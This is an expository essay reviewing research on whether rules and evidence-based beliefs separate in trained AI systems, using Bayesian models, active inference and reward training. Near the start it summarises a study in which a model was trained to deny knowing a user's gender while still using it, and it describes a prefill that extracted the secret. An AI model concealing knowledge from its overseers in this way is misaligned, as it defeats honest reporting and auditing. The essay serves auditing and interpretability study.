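# Whether rules can be kept separate from evidence in a trained AI system

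## What it means to keep a rule separate from the evidence

Companies that build AI systems give them rules, which are constraints on what a system may do or say, such as which requests to refuse, which subjects to avoid, and whose instructions take priority. The system also has to estimate what is true from evidence, meaning its training data and whatever text or measurements it receives while running. In ordinary software, a programmer can keep the rules and the estimation in different files. In a system that learns, one training process usually produces both and stores them in the same set of numbers. Anyone who retrains, adjusts or audits such a system therefore has to ask whether changing a rule will also change what the system estimates to be true, and whether new evidence will weaken a rule that its designers meant to be fixed.

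Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a small example of the problem. They further trained Gemma 2 9B, Google's language model, on 500 questions that people might ask about their own health or daily life, with answers that all suited a user of one gender, such as a woman. The user's gender never appeared in the data. Other examples trained the model to deny having this information. When asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", the trained model replies that it does not know. Yet on two-option questions where the right answer depends on the user's gender, it scores far above the original model, which does little better than chance, and about as well as the original model does when the prompt states the gender.

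The training changed the answer to one kind of question and left the fact available for others. The denial was also easy to bypass. When the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", a second model reading the result could name the gender more than 90% of the time. Looking inside the network worked less well, because the model can produce a denial without computing the gender at all. However, a single short training run put in both the fact and the denial, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets arising from longer, multi-stage training could be spread more widely through a network and be harder to find.

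### Saying and believing

Calling the model's grasp of the gender a "belief" is shorthand, and researchers have tried to define it more precisely. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, look for three properties. A believed claim should affect answers on related matters, it should survive challenge, and the network should represent it much as it represents true statements. They planted false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for instance that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. When a prompt asserted this claim, the model used it in recipes and in estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs, but often dropped it after four rounds of argument with another model. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the claim for granted made the belief more resistant to challenge, except where the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. *Can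 you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training models to absorb whatever facts a prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the resulting beliefs when challenged.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a model in what to say also changes what it believes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They scored statements on an internal scale where 0 is typical of falsehoods and 1 is typical of truths. The scores of falsehoods that the figure would have accepted rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them under challenge 14% of the time. A more intensive method of character training raised the internal score by 0.12 and the rate of defence to 62%. *Training language models on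 first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a stronger effect from training on speech alone. Its models were trained in one setting, playing an ordinary person who talks with a counsellor, and the shift in belief kept 44–88% of its size in other settings. A designer therefore cannot assume that a rule purely about output will leave a model's beliefs unchanged.

### Two meanings of "policy"

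The word "policy" has two meanings that are easily confused in discussions of this subject. In a company's documents, a policy is a rule, such as "do not disclose personal information". In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a policy is the learned mapping from situations to actions. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, uses the word in this second sense. Here, "rule" refers to the first sense and "response policy" to the second. The gender model's rule is a single prohibition, while its response policy is everything it does, including the tailored health advice.

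A response policy depends on beliefs but does not uniquely identify them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers: a belief, the probabilities of choosing each option given that belief, and the option finally chosen. Different beliefs can lead to the same choice probabilities, and different choice probabilities can lead to the same choice. The models in the study recommended flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. A version trained on the user's true choices matched an ideal statistical reasoner's recommendation 69% of the time, compared with 84% for a version trained on that reasoner's own recommendations. Weaker beliefs explained part of the gap. But the weaker model's internal states also held more information about the user than the model used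 in its recommendations, which could not have been discovered from the recommendations alone.

### Priors, evidence and log-odds

Probability theory gives an exact account of what evidence should do to a belief. Let H be a claim and E some evidence. The prior P(H) is the probability of the claim before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

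P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Writing the same equation for "not H" and dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that on this log-odds scale, the strength of a piece of evidence is the distance it moves the belief.

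Suppose the prior odds of a claim are 1 to 1,000, and we make three independent observations, each ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become 1/1,000 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1, a probability of one half. In base-10 logarithms, the same calculation is −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. The observations must be independent because three reports copied from one source would count only once.

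If the prior is exactly zero, its log-odds are minus infinity, and no finite amount of evidence can change them. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name Cromwell's rule for the resulting advice to give probability 0 only to logical falsehoods and probability 1 only to logical truths. He named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

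So a designer who can only set the prior has no good way to stop a system from asserting H. A soft prior, low but above zero, only delays the conclusion. At odds of 1 to a million, six of the observations above bring the system to even odds, and a seventh makes H more likely than not. A hard prior of zero does stop the system from concluding H, but the system can then learn nothing about H. If H is true, the system must explain the evidence by becoming more confident in something false.

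There is another place to put the rule. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe a model's decisions with a degree of belief z and a threshold τ, the probability above which its instructions tell it to act:

log-odds of acting = α + β × [log-odds(z) − log-odds(τ)]

Here α is the model's general tendency to act, and β is how sharply it responds to the threshold. In one of their tests, the model had to decide whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. A threshold of one third is right if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. For the most capable models, a single value of z per case predicted the answers to 16 different prompts with high accuracy.

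In this scheme, a total ban on asserting H sets the threshold τ to 1 and leaves z free to follow the evidence. Someone who asks only about H can't distinguish this system from one with a prior of zero, because neither ever asserts H. The difference appears in other tasks that depend on H, which is where Cywiński and colleagues found the user's gender. Smolin and Wilder's formula describes only behaviour, so finding out whether a network stores z and τ in separate places requires examining its internals.

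### Inside a neural network

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, and a modern language model has billions of them. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. At each layer, a modern language model computes several thousand activations for every word or word fragment. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Because it changes the weights, it can change the activations for any later input, even one unrelated to the new data.

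A list of several thousand activations marks a point in a space with as many dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some concept varies. A simple way to find one for truth is to average the activations for many true statements, do the same for false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by the matching entry of a direction and adds up the results. If the direction is for truth, a high total counts as "true". Steering changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, or removing it from them, while the model runs.

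### Four tests of separation

With these tools a researcher can ask whether a rule and a belief are separate in four different senses.

1. Separate reading: one probe recovers the rule and another recovers the belief, and both stay accurate when the two point to different outputs.
2. Orthogonality: the two directions stand at right angles, so that the cosine of the angle between them is zero.
3. Separate change: an intervention on one leaves the other as it was.
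4. Persistence: the two stay apart when the model undergoes further training.

"Entanglement" means failing at least one of these tests, and the word is of little use unless the writer names the test.

A system can pass one test of separation and fail another. For example, we may be able to read something in a model without being able to change it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the activations behind a truth probe into thousands of smaller features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped the model's true-or-false answer on up to 27% of statements. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Much of what the probe read therefore had little effect on the answer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes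 a similar gap in medical question answering, where probes could detect failures that steering along a fixed direction did not repair.

Steering can also work where decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a direction made a Llama model name the first letter of a word with 96% accuracy, but decoding the activations through the model's own output layer recovered the answer only about 5% of the time. Even where both operations work, they favour different directions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that they differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A good probe gives less weight to dimensions in which true statements vary widely, while steering works best closer to the plain difference of averages. An auditor who finds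 an excellent probe for a belief may therefore need a different direction to change it.

Orthogonality is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a near-zero cosine may only reflect the size of the space. Later layers can also combine what an earlier layer kept separate, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are orthogonal.

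A measurement on a model's current weights cannot establish persistence. Sturgeon and colleagues compared truth directions before and after fine-tuning. Role-play training barely changed the direction, with a cosine of about 0.97 between the old and new versions. Training on harmful advice, which made the model misbehave well beyond the subject of that advice, changed it much more, with a cosine of about 0.58. A probe fitted before such training may need refitting afterward.

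### Three ways a rule and evidence interact

The cases that follow range from small statistical models to large language models. They differ in which of these tests they pass and in how rule and evidence affect each other. Smolin and Wilder's z and τ help distinguish the possibilities.

A rule distorts belief when imposing it changes z while the evidence stays the same. The blog post *Do polymath LLMs love Big Brother* describes a human version of this, in which people in societies with required beliefs usually comply by adopting strong priors in favour of those beliefs and avoiding related topics. Whether censored language models do something similar is an empirical question.

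Evidence erodes a rule when facts, arguments or new training data change τ or make the system ignore it. Something similar happened with the prompted claims in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, where the system stopped following a designer's instruction to treat something as true in response to argument. That was an improvement because the claim was false. But a system should not abandon a rule against helping to build weapons because someone makes a clever case for an exception.

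A rule may legitimately require facts to be applied. If a new laboratory result raises a patient's probability of kidney disease from 20% to 40%, a system that recommends screening when the probability is above one third should change its recommendation, while its rule stays the same.

From the output alone, this last case can look just like erosion. Asking the model for a probability as well as a decision can help distinguish the two. If the probability has risen past the threshold, the rule is working as intended. If the decision has changed but the probability has not, the threshold has moved. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities measure the underlying belief fairly well in highly capable models. This method fails when the rule also covers the probability. The gender model, which was trained to deny knowing the user's gender, would probably give the same denial when asked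 for a probability. An auditor would then have to ask questions about other subjects or write the beginning of the model's reply.

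## Goals and assumptions written into a probability model

In a small statistical model, we can calculate exactly how far a rule shifts a belief. Suppose a heating system measures a room's temperature with two sensors. Let φ be the true temperature, in degrees above some set point. A reference sensor gives ten readings, each equal to φ plus random noise with a variance of 1, and their average is 0. A cheap sensor gives a thousand readings with the same noise variance, but they may all share a constant bias η, so they measure φ + η. Their average is 1.

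The designer has no opinion about the temperature and gives φ a flat prior, but wants the system to trust the cheap sensor and writes this rule into the model as a prior on η with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The standard deviation is 0.1 degrees, so a bias of one degree would be ten standard deviations from the mean. *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models* (Tan, Nott and Frazier, 2025) uses a model of this form to show how one faulty part of a model can spoil the rest. The form goes back to work by Liu and colleagues in 2009.

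### How the rule moves the estimate

The average of the ten reference readings has a variance of 1/10 around φ, and so a precision (one divided by the variance) of 10. The average of the thousand cheap readings has a variance of 1/1000 around φ + η. Because η is uncertain too, with variance 0.01, this average has a total variance of 0.011 around φ, and so a precision of 90.9. With a flat prior, the posterior mean of φ is the average of the two results, weighted by precision:

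mean of φ = (10 × 0 + 90.9 × 1) / (10 + 90.9) = 0.90

For any given φ, the cheap readings suggest a bias of 1 − φ, and the prior shrinks this towards zero by a factor of 0.01/0.011, or 0.91:

mean of η = 0.91 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.09

The system therefore estimates that the room is 0.9 degrees above the set point and that the cheap sensor is nearly accurate. If so, the ten reference readings were off by almost three standard errors. That is unlikely, but under this prior it is far more likely than a bias of one degree.

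Here the rule has distorted a belief, and even an infinite number of cheap readings would not correct it. The estimate would stay at 0.91 because the uncertainty about the bias would remain. Lowering the estimate to 0.5 would take 91 reference readings averaging 0. If the designer made the rule absolute by setting the variance of η to zero, the estimate would rise to 0.99.

### Cutting the link

Statisticians who distrust one part of a model can stop it from influencing another part, a technique known as cutting feedback. Write x for the reference readings and y for the cheap ones. The ordinary posterior is a product:

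p(φ, η | x, y) = p(φ | x, y) × p(η | φ, y)

and the estimate of φ has two ingredients of its own:

p(φ | x, y) ∝ p(φ | x) × p(y | φ)

Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, call p(y | φ) the feedback term. It measures how well a given temperature predicts the cheap readings, averaged over the possible biases, and it is the only route by which the prior on η reaches φ. The cut posterior leaves it out:

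p_cut(φ, η | x, y) = p(φ | x) × p(η | φ, y)

Now φ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1, as if the cheap sensor did not exist. The mean of η is 0.91 × (1 − 0) = 0.91.

| | Ordinary posterior (mean ± standard deviation) | Cut posterior (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature φ | 0.90 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.32 |
| Bias η | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.91 ± 0.29 |

The designer can now tighten or loosen the prior on η without moving the estimated temperature from 0. The cut posterior therefore passes the test of separate change in this direction. It fails in the other direction, as it should, because new reference readings that moved φ would also move the estimated bias. The rule also still affects the estimate of η, which is 0.91 instead of 1, so the system expects the cheap sensor to average about 0.91 even though a thousand readings have averaged 1.

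In *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, Frazier and Nott (2023) describe a study of human papillomavirus (HPV) and cervical cancer in 13 countries. One part of the model uses surveys to estimate how common the virus is in each country. Another part relates those rates to cancer cases, using a formula that fits badly. In the ordinary analysis, the poor fit distorts the estimated infection rates, which then distort the estimated link between infection and cancer. When analysts cut the feedback, they estimate the infection rates from the surveys alone. Similarly, analysts who study a medical treatment without a randomised trial often estimate each patient's chance of receiving it before they look at the outcomes. As Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob (2021) explain in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, this copies the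 order of events in a trial, where researchers assign treatments before anyone knows the results.

However, cutting the link to another quantity does not protect the quantity of interest from a rule that the designer puts directly on it. Tan and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which φ and η were both 5, while the prior on η had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ordinary 95% intervals for φ contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 94% for the cut posterior. They then gave φ a confident but wrong prior, centred on 10, and coverage fell to 43% for the ordinary posterior and 81% for the cut one.

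### What the cut costs

The cut posterior leaves out a thousand temperature readings, and its standard deviation for φ is three times as large as the ordinary one. If the cheap sensor were accurate, this would be a waste. For a true bias of η, the expected squared error of the ordinary estimate of φ is about 0.81η² + 0.002, while that of the cut estimate is 0.1 whatever the bias. The ordinary analysis is therefore more accurate whenever the bias is smaller than about 0.35 degrees, so a designer with good grounds for the rule would make the estimate less accurate by cutting.

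The cut posterior also doesn't come from fitting a single model to all the data at once. It combines an answer from one part of the model with an answer from another, and conditioning the original model on x and y would give a different result. Pompe and colleagues say that statisticians still consider the method "arguably unorthodox". They show that its intervals can contain the true values more or less often than their stated level. It is also harder to compute, since the feedback term that must be removed usually has no simple formula. One solution is to draw many values of φ and run a separate simulation of η for each.

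One compromise between the two posteriors is a semi-modular posterior, in which the analyst raises the likelihood of the suspect data to a power γ between 0 and 1 when estimating φ. Setting γ to 0 gives the cut posterior, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary one. In the heating example, this counts the thousand suspect readings as 1,000γ readings. The effect is far from proportional to γ. The estimated temperature is 0.83 when γ = 0.1 and still 0.48 when γ = 0.01.

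Frazier and Nott prove that when the suspect part of the model is only mildly wrong, a well-chosen compromise has a lower expected error than the cut posterior. But Nott and colleagues report that the best way to choose γ is an open question. Measuring the gap between the cut and ordinary posteriors can help, since a wide gap suggests that the suspect part conflicts with the rest. An auditor could make the same comparison in any system that can run with and without the part that contains the rule, by checking which estimates change.

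### Preferences as priors

The prior on η is an assumption about the world, but a prior can also express a goal. This happens in active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain how organisms perceive and act. The agent has a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over the hidden states of the world s, its own observations o, and its possible plans π. It gives a high prior probability to the observations it is meant to seek, and this prior takes the place of rewards. A heater built this way would have a prior on which thermometer readings of 20 degrees are likely, and would choose plans that make its readings match that prior.

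Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, write the model for each time step as

p̃(s, o, π) = p(π) × p(s | o, π) × p̃(o | π)

where the tilde marks a distribution that leans towards preferred outcomes. A designer who starts from a reward r can set the preference in proportion to exp(r), so that each extra unit of reward makes an observation about 2.7 times as likely. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) uses the same formula, but writes the agent's predictions as one set of factors and multiplies them by separate "preference priors".

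Control as inference, which comes from reinforcement learning, adds an extra yes-or-no variable for "optimality" and leaves the model of the world as it was:

p(s, o, a, optimal) = p(optimal | s, a) × p(o | s) × p(s | previous s, previous a) × p(a | s)

p(optimal | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here a is an action, and rewards must be zero or negative so that the exponential is a valid probability. The agent supposes that it will turn out to have acted optimally, and infers which actions would make that likely. (The exponential of a reward also appears when developers train language models on human approval.)

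Millidge and colleagues argue that active inference loses a degree of freedom. In control as inference, p(o | s) describes what the thermometer shows at each temperature, and a separate factor describes how desirable each temperature is. In active inference, one distribution over observations has to describe both. To make the comparison precise, the researchers constructed a hybrid agent that follows active inference but has its preferences in the likelihood, p̃(o | s), where the description of the senses would normally go. Its objective is identical to that of control as inference in a world where the agent sees the state directly and needs no model of its senses.

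The resulting world model leans towards predicting that the agent will get what it prefers. An auditor who found that the heater's model gave a 90% probability to a reading of 20 degrees would not know whether that number was a forecast or a goal. Control as inference represents forecasts and goals separately, so the auditor could look up each one.

### Why a separate variable is not enough

A separate optimality variable does not automatically keep goals out of beliefs. Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of −3, or a gamble that gives 0 with probability 10% and −10 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is −9, so the safe action is much better on average. But if the probability of "optimal" is exp(reward), it is about 5% for the safe action and slightly over 10% for the gamble. An agent that conditions on being optimal will favour the gamble by two to one. If it conditions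 on both gambling and being optimal, it will also put the probability of winning at 99.96%, when the true figure is 10%.

The standard remedy is to require the agent's beliefs about what happens next to match its model of the world, whatever it assumes about success. Millidge and colleagues explain that without this requirement, the agent acts as if it could change the laws of its environment to avoid bad outcomes. With the requirement, the agent weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward and favours the safe action by about 400 to one. The requirement works much like cutting feedback, because it stops the agent from treating assumed success as evidence about the world.

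### The case for active inference

Active inference gets something in return for its biased model. An agent of this kind scores a plan by adding two quantities:

value of a plan = expected log-preference for the observations + expected information gain about the states

The information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs. It appears because the preferences are in the prior. A standard test is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other, and a cue in a third location that reveals which is which. Visiting the cue brings no cheese but removes the uncertainty, so the information gain counts in favour of going there. In Millidge and colleagues' comparison, control as inference has no such term, and its agents explore only by adding randomness to their actions.

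Some supporters also reject the claim that the theory mixes beliefs with preferences. In the paper *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, identify an agent's beliefs with its posterior over hidden states and its desires with its prior preferences over observations. The agent can then represent that the room is cold while preferring a reading of 20 degrees, and the difference drives its behaviour. They argue that an observer can inspect each component to explain an action. They expect outside constraints to become less effective as agents get better at seeking out information, and they recommend controlling such agents by adjusting their preferences.

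Whether this is right depends on the version of the theory. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, point out that researchers have combined the desired distribution with the generative model in different ways, and no basic principle determines which way to use. Some multiply the two directly. The product is generally not a proper probability distribution, and the method is a special case of control as inference. In the more popular version, preferences enter only through the score that the agent gives its actions.

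That popular version of active inference fits Wilson and colleagues' description fairly well because practitioners use one objective for perception and another for action. The theory's central idea is that perception and action both minimise one quantity, the free energy. Taken literally, this would let preferences influence the agent's estimate of the current state. Gottwald and Braun call the use of separate objectives a design choice that does not follow from the mathematics. So an active inference agent can keep beliefs and preferences apart if its programmers build it that way, and an auditor would need to check the code that updates the agent's beliefs.

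### How preferences affect what an agent learns

Preferences can also change beliefs indirectly, because they determine where an agent goes and what it sees. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested this in a three-by-three grid. The agents started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, without knowing in advance how their actions would move them. They considered 256 plans of four moves, six of which led to the goal.

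The researchers compared hard preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one square, with soft preferences, which spread it over squares according to their distance from the goal. They also gave some agents an intermediate goal for each step. They trained ten agents of each of the four types for 200 episodes.

Agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals did best, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onward. Those with soft preferences and intermediate goals took longer and sometimes failed even late in training. Agents without intermediate goals learned more slowly, and their success fell sharply around episode 50, though those with soft preferences did slightly better than those with hard ones. But the agents without intermediate goals eventually found all six routes and learned more about how their environment worked, while those with intermediate goals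 mostly kept to one route. The agents that kept to one route would probably have had more trouble if something had blocked it, although the experiment did not test this.

Each agent in the experiment had one distribution for its preferences and another for its predictions. Changing the preferences still changed the agent's beliefs, because it led the agent to gather different evidence. Any agent that chooses its own observations has this problem, including one based on control as inference. Scientist AI, a proposal for a predictor trained to have no goals, is partly an attempt to avoid it.

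The experiment also revealed a flaw in how these agents compare predictions with preferences. They penalise a plan by its "risk", which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between where the plan is predicted to lead and where the agent prefers to be. If a hard preference puts 92% on the goal and 1% on each of the other eight squares, a plan that certainly leads to a wrong square has a risk of 4.6 for that step. A plan whose result is completely unknown, with equal probability on all nine squares, has a risk of only 1.9.

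Without intermediate goals, even a successful plan spends its first three steps on wrong squares, giving it a total risk of 13.9. A plan the agent has never tried has a total risk of only 7.6. Lack of knowledge therefore makes a plan look better, and Torresan and colleagues found that some failing plans came to look more probable than successful ones. The agents usually reached the goal anyway, because they chose each move by adding up the support for it across all plans. The flaw also led them to try unfamiliar plans and learn where they led. Soft preferences reduce the effect.

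### Different beliefs, same choices

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give a more general reason why it is hard to tell beliefs from preferences. Decision theory evaluates a plan by multiplying the probability p of each outcome by its utility u and adding up the results. Since only these products matter, one can shift weight between the two. Choose positive numbers α and β such that α + βu is positive for every outcome, and replace the original values with

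new p = (α + βu) × p, rescaled to add up to 1

new u = u / (α + βu)

If the original plan had expected utility V, the new one has V / (α + βV). This increases with V, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

For example, suppose one plan succeeds with probability 50% and another with probability 30%, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. The expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.3. With α and β both equal to 1, the success probabilities become 67% and 46%, and success is worth only 0.5. The expected utilities are then 0.33 and 0.23, so an agent that is optimistic about success but values it less makes the same choice as a realistic agent that values it more.

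Rosas and colleagues also show that any set of utilities can become a probability distribution if you exponentiate and rescale them. Maximising expected utility is then the same as choosing plans whose outcomes are probable under that distribution. Active inference does this when it turns preferences into priors, and the conversion does not by itself change what an agent does. So whether a designer writes a goal as utilities or probabilities matters less than whether the system stores the goal separately from its predictions.

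The result means that an auditor can't tell from choices alone whether a system has an accurate picture of the world. If the system also reports probabilities, the auditor can compare them with what happens, and the optimist's 67% will turn out to be too high. The auditor can also set the decision threshold, as Smolin and Wilder did, but that works only to the extent that the model adopts it.

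## Rules taught by reward

Developers teach a language model its rules mainly through rewards, and rarely write them into an explicit formula like those in the last section. They first train the model to predict text, a stage called pretraining that gives it most of its knowledge. Usually, people then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

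The model learns a rule such as "do not recommend doses" only through these scores. But people also prefer answers that are accurate, clear or polite, and the score combines all of these preferences into one number. A low score therefore does not show whether the answer was false or forbidden.

### What reward training aims at

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong if developers maximise reward alone. The best response policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, the model's text becomes repetitive and less fluent. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original model gives to an answer x, π(x) the probability after training, and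 r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximise

average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the original.

We can find the best π in a few steps. The divergence is the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) under π, so the whole objective equals

−β × average of [log π(x) − log π₀(x) − r(x)/β]

The last two terms in the bracket are minus the logarithm of π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β). Dividing that product by its sum over all answers, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, which we can call π*. The objective becomes

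β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore π = π*, or

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

This has the form of Bayes' rule. When we compare two answers, Z cancels, and in natural logarithms

new log-odds = old log-odds + reward advantage / β

Suppose the original model gives the true answer to a question 80% of the time and an approved but false answer 20% of the time. The odds of the approved answer are 1 to 4. With β = 1, a reward advantage of 2 multiplies those odds by e², or 7.4, and the approved answer's share rises from 20% to 65%. With β = 0.5, the factor is e⁴, or 55, and the share rises to 93%.

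In the heating example, the rule was a prior that evidence had to overcome. Here the pretrained model is the prior, and the rule enters as if it were evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7.4. Korbak and colleagues derive the formula from control as inference, where the "evidence" is the assumption that the output is optimal. This assumption concerns which answer earns approval, not which answer is true, but it has the same role in the calculation as a fact about the world.

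The same reward therefore enforces a rule unevenly. If the original model gives the true answer 99.9% of the time, a reward advantage of 2 with β = 1 raises the probability of the approved answer to only 0.7%. The rule has the most effect where the original model's answers were divided, so a developer who tests it on doubtful questions will overestimate how well it holds on questions the model almost always answered correctly.

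A finite reward cannot make a rule absolute. Korbak and colleagues describe an absolute rule as multiplying the original model's probability for each answer, π₀(x), by 1 if the answer is permitted and by 0 if it is forbidden, for instance because it contains a curse word. This removes the forbidden answers and preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted ones. Developers can get the same distribution without training by sampling from the original model and discarding answers that break the rule. This leaves the original model unchanged, so an auditor can still query it, whereas training puts the rule into the same weights as the knowledge.

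### What the prior is a belief about

Calling π₀ a belief needs some care, because a pretrained model predicts text. Its 80% forecasts what someone would write, which may differ from how probable the claim is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process that collects the training data to a camera pointed at the world. To predict the camera's output well, a model needs some representation of the world behind it. When developers condition the model on an observation, it infers the hidden facts that would best explain that observation. Hubinger and colleagues count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a model, although they are unsure how well this picture fits training on human feedback.

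When the approved answer is false, this picture allows the model two inferences. It might infer that the claim is true, since people keep asserting it, which would change what it believes. Or it might infer that the speaker is someone who says such things whatever the facts, which would change only which speaker it imitates. Both inferences raise the probability of the approved answer by the same amount, so we cannot tell from the formula which one training will produce.

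### Different histories, same answers

A second model initially gives each answer 50% of the time. With β = 1, a reward advantage of 0.61 for the approved answer also raises its probability to 65%.

| | Approved answer before training | Reward advantage | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed model | 20% | 2 | 65% | 93% |
| Undecided model | 50% | 0.61 | 65% | 77% |

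The informed model needed a strong rule to overcome what it had learned, while the undecided model needed only a weak one. An auditor who sees 65% cannot tell which model produced it. With access to the original model, the auditor can subtract the old log-odds (−1.39 for the informed model) from the new (0.61) and recover the reward advantage of 2. Training a second version with a different β would also distinguish the two models, as the last column shows. Both methods assume that training reached its theoretical optimum, which real training only approximates.

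The trade-off between probability and utility in the last section also arises when the value of a prize depends on how the world turns out, which decision theorists call state-dependent utility. If money is worth twice as much to a market trader on a wet day as on a dry one, and she would pay the same for a £100 bet on rain as for one on dry weather, then her probability of rain is one third, not one half. The standard method of deriving a person's probabilities from bets, set out by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, avoids this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world, but the assumption cannot be confirmed from the bets. An auditor of a system trained by reward faces a similar problem, because approval may be worth more on some subjects than on others.

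Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. They divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

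Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out such explanations by preferring simpler ones, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward function and planner. In one absurd explanation, the agent wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, it wants, at each moment, to do exactly what it does. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the agent wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what it wants. For example, a model that tries to tell the truth and has accurate beliefs gives the same answers to yes-or-no questions as one that tries to mislead and is wrong about everything.

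The result assumes that the observer knows the agent's behaviour perfectly, so more observations would not help. An assumption from outside the data would help, for example that the agent is reasonably competent at getting what it wants. Someone auditing a neural network can also examine its activations, compare it with the model from before reward training, or change one of its beliefs and see what it does.

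### What happens to calibration

If reward training mixes rules into beliefs, the damage may show up in the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

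The formula for π* implies that training can ruin a model's calibration even when the reward depends only on accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model cannot tell certain questions apart, and answer A is right for 80% of them and B for the rest. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If β is 0.1, this difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of A by e⁶, from 4 to 1 to about 1,600 to 1. The model now answers A 99.9% of the time, though A is still right for only 80% of the questions. Answering A every time maximizes the average reward, so the model's output probability now reflects which answer it chooses rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

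Experiments have found this kind of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, review evidence that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that later training makes their calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks contribute to this by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented the effect of human-feedback training on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

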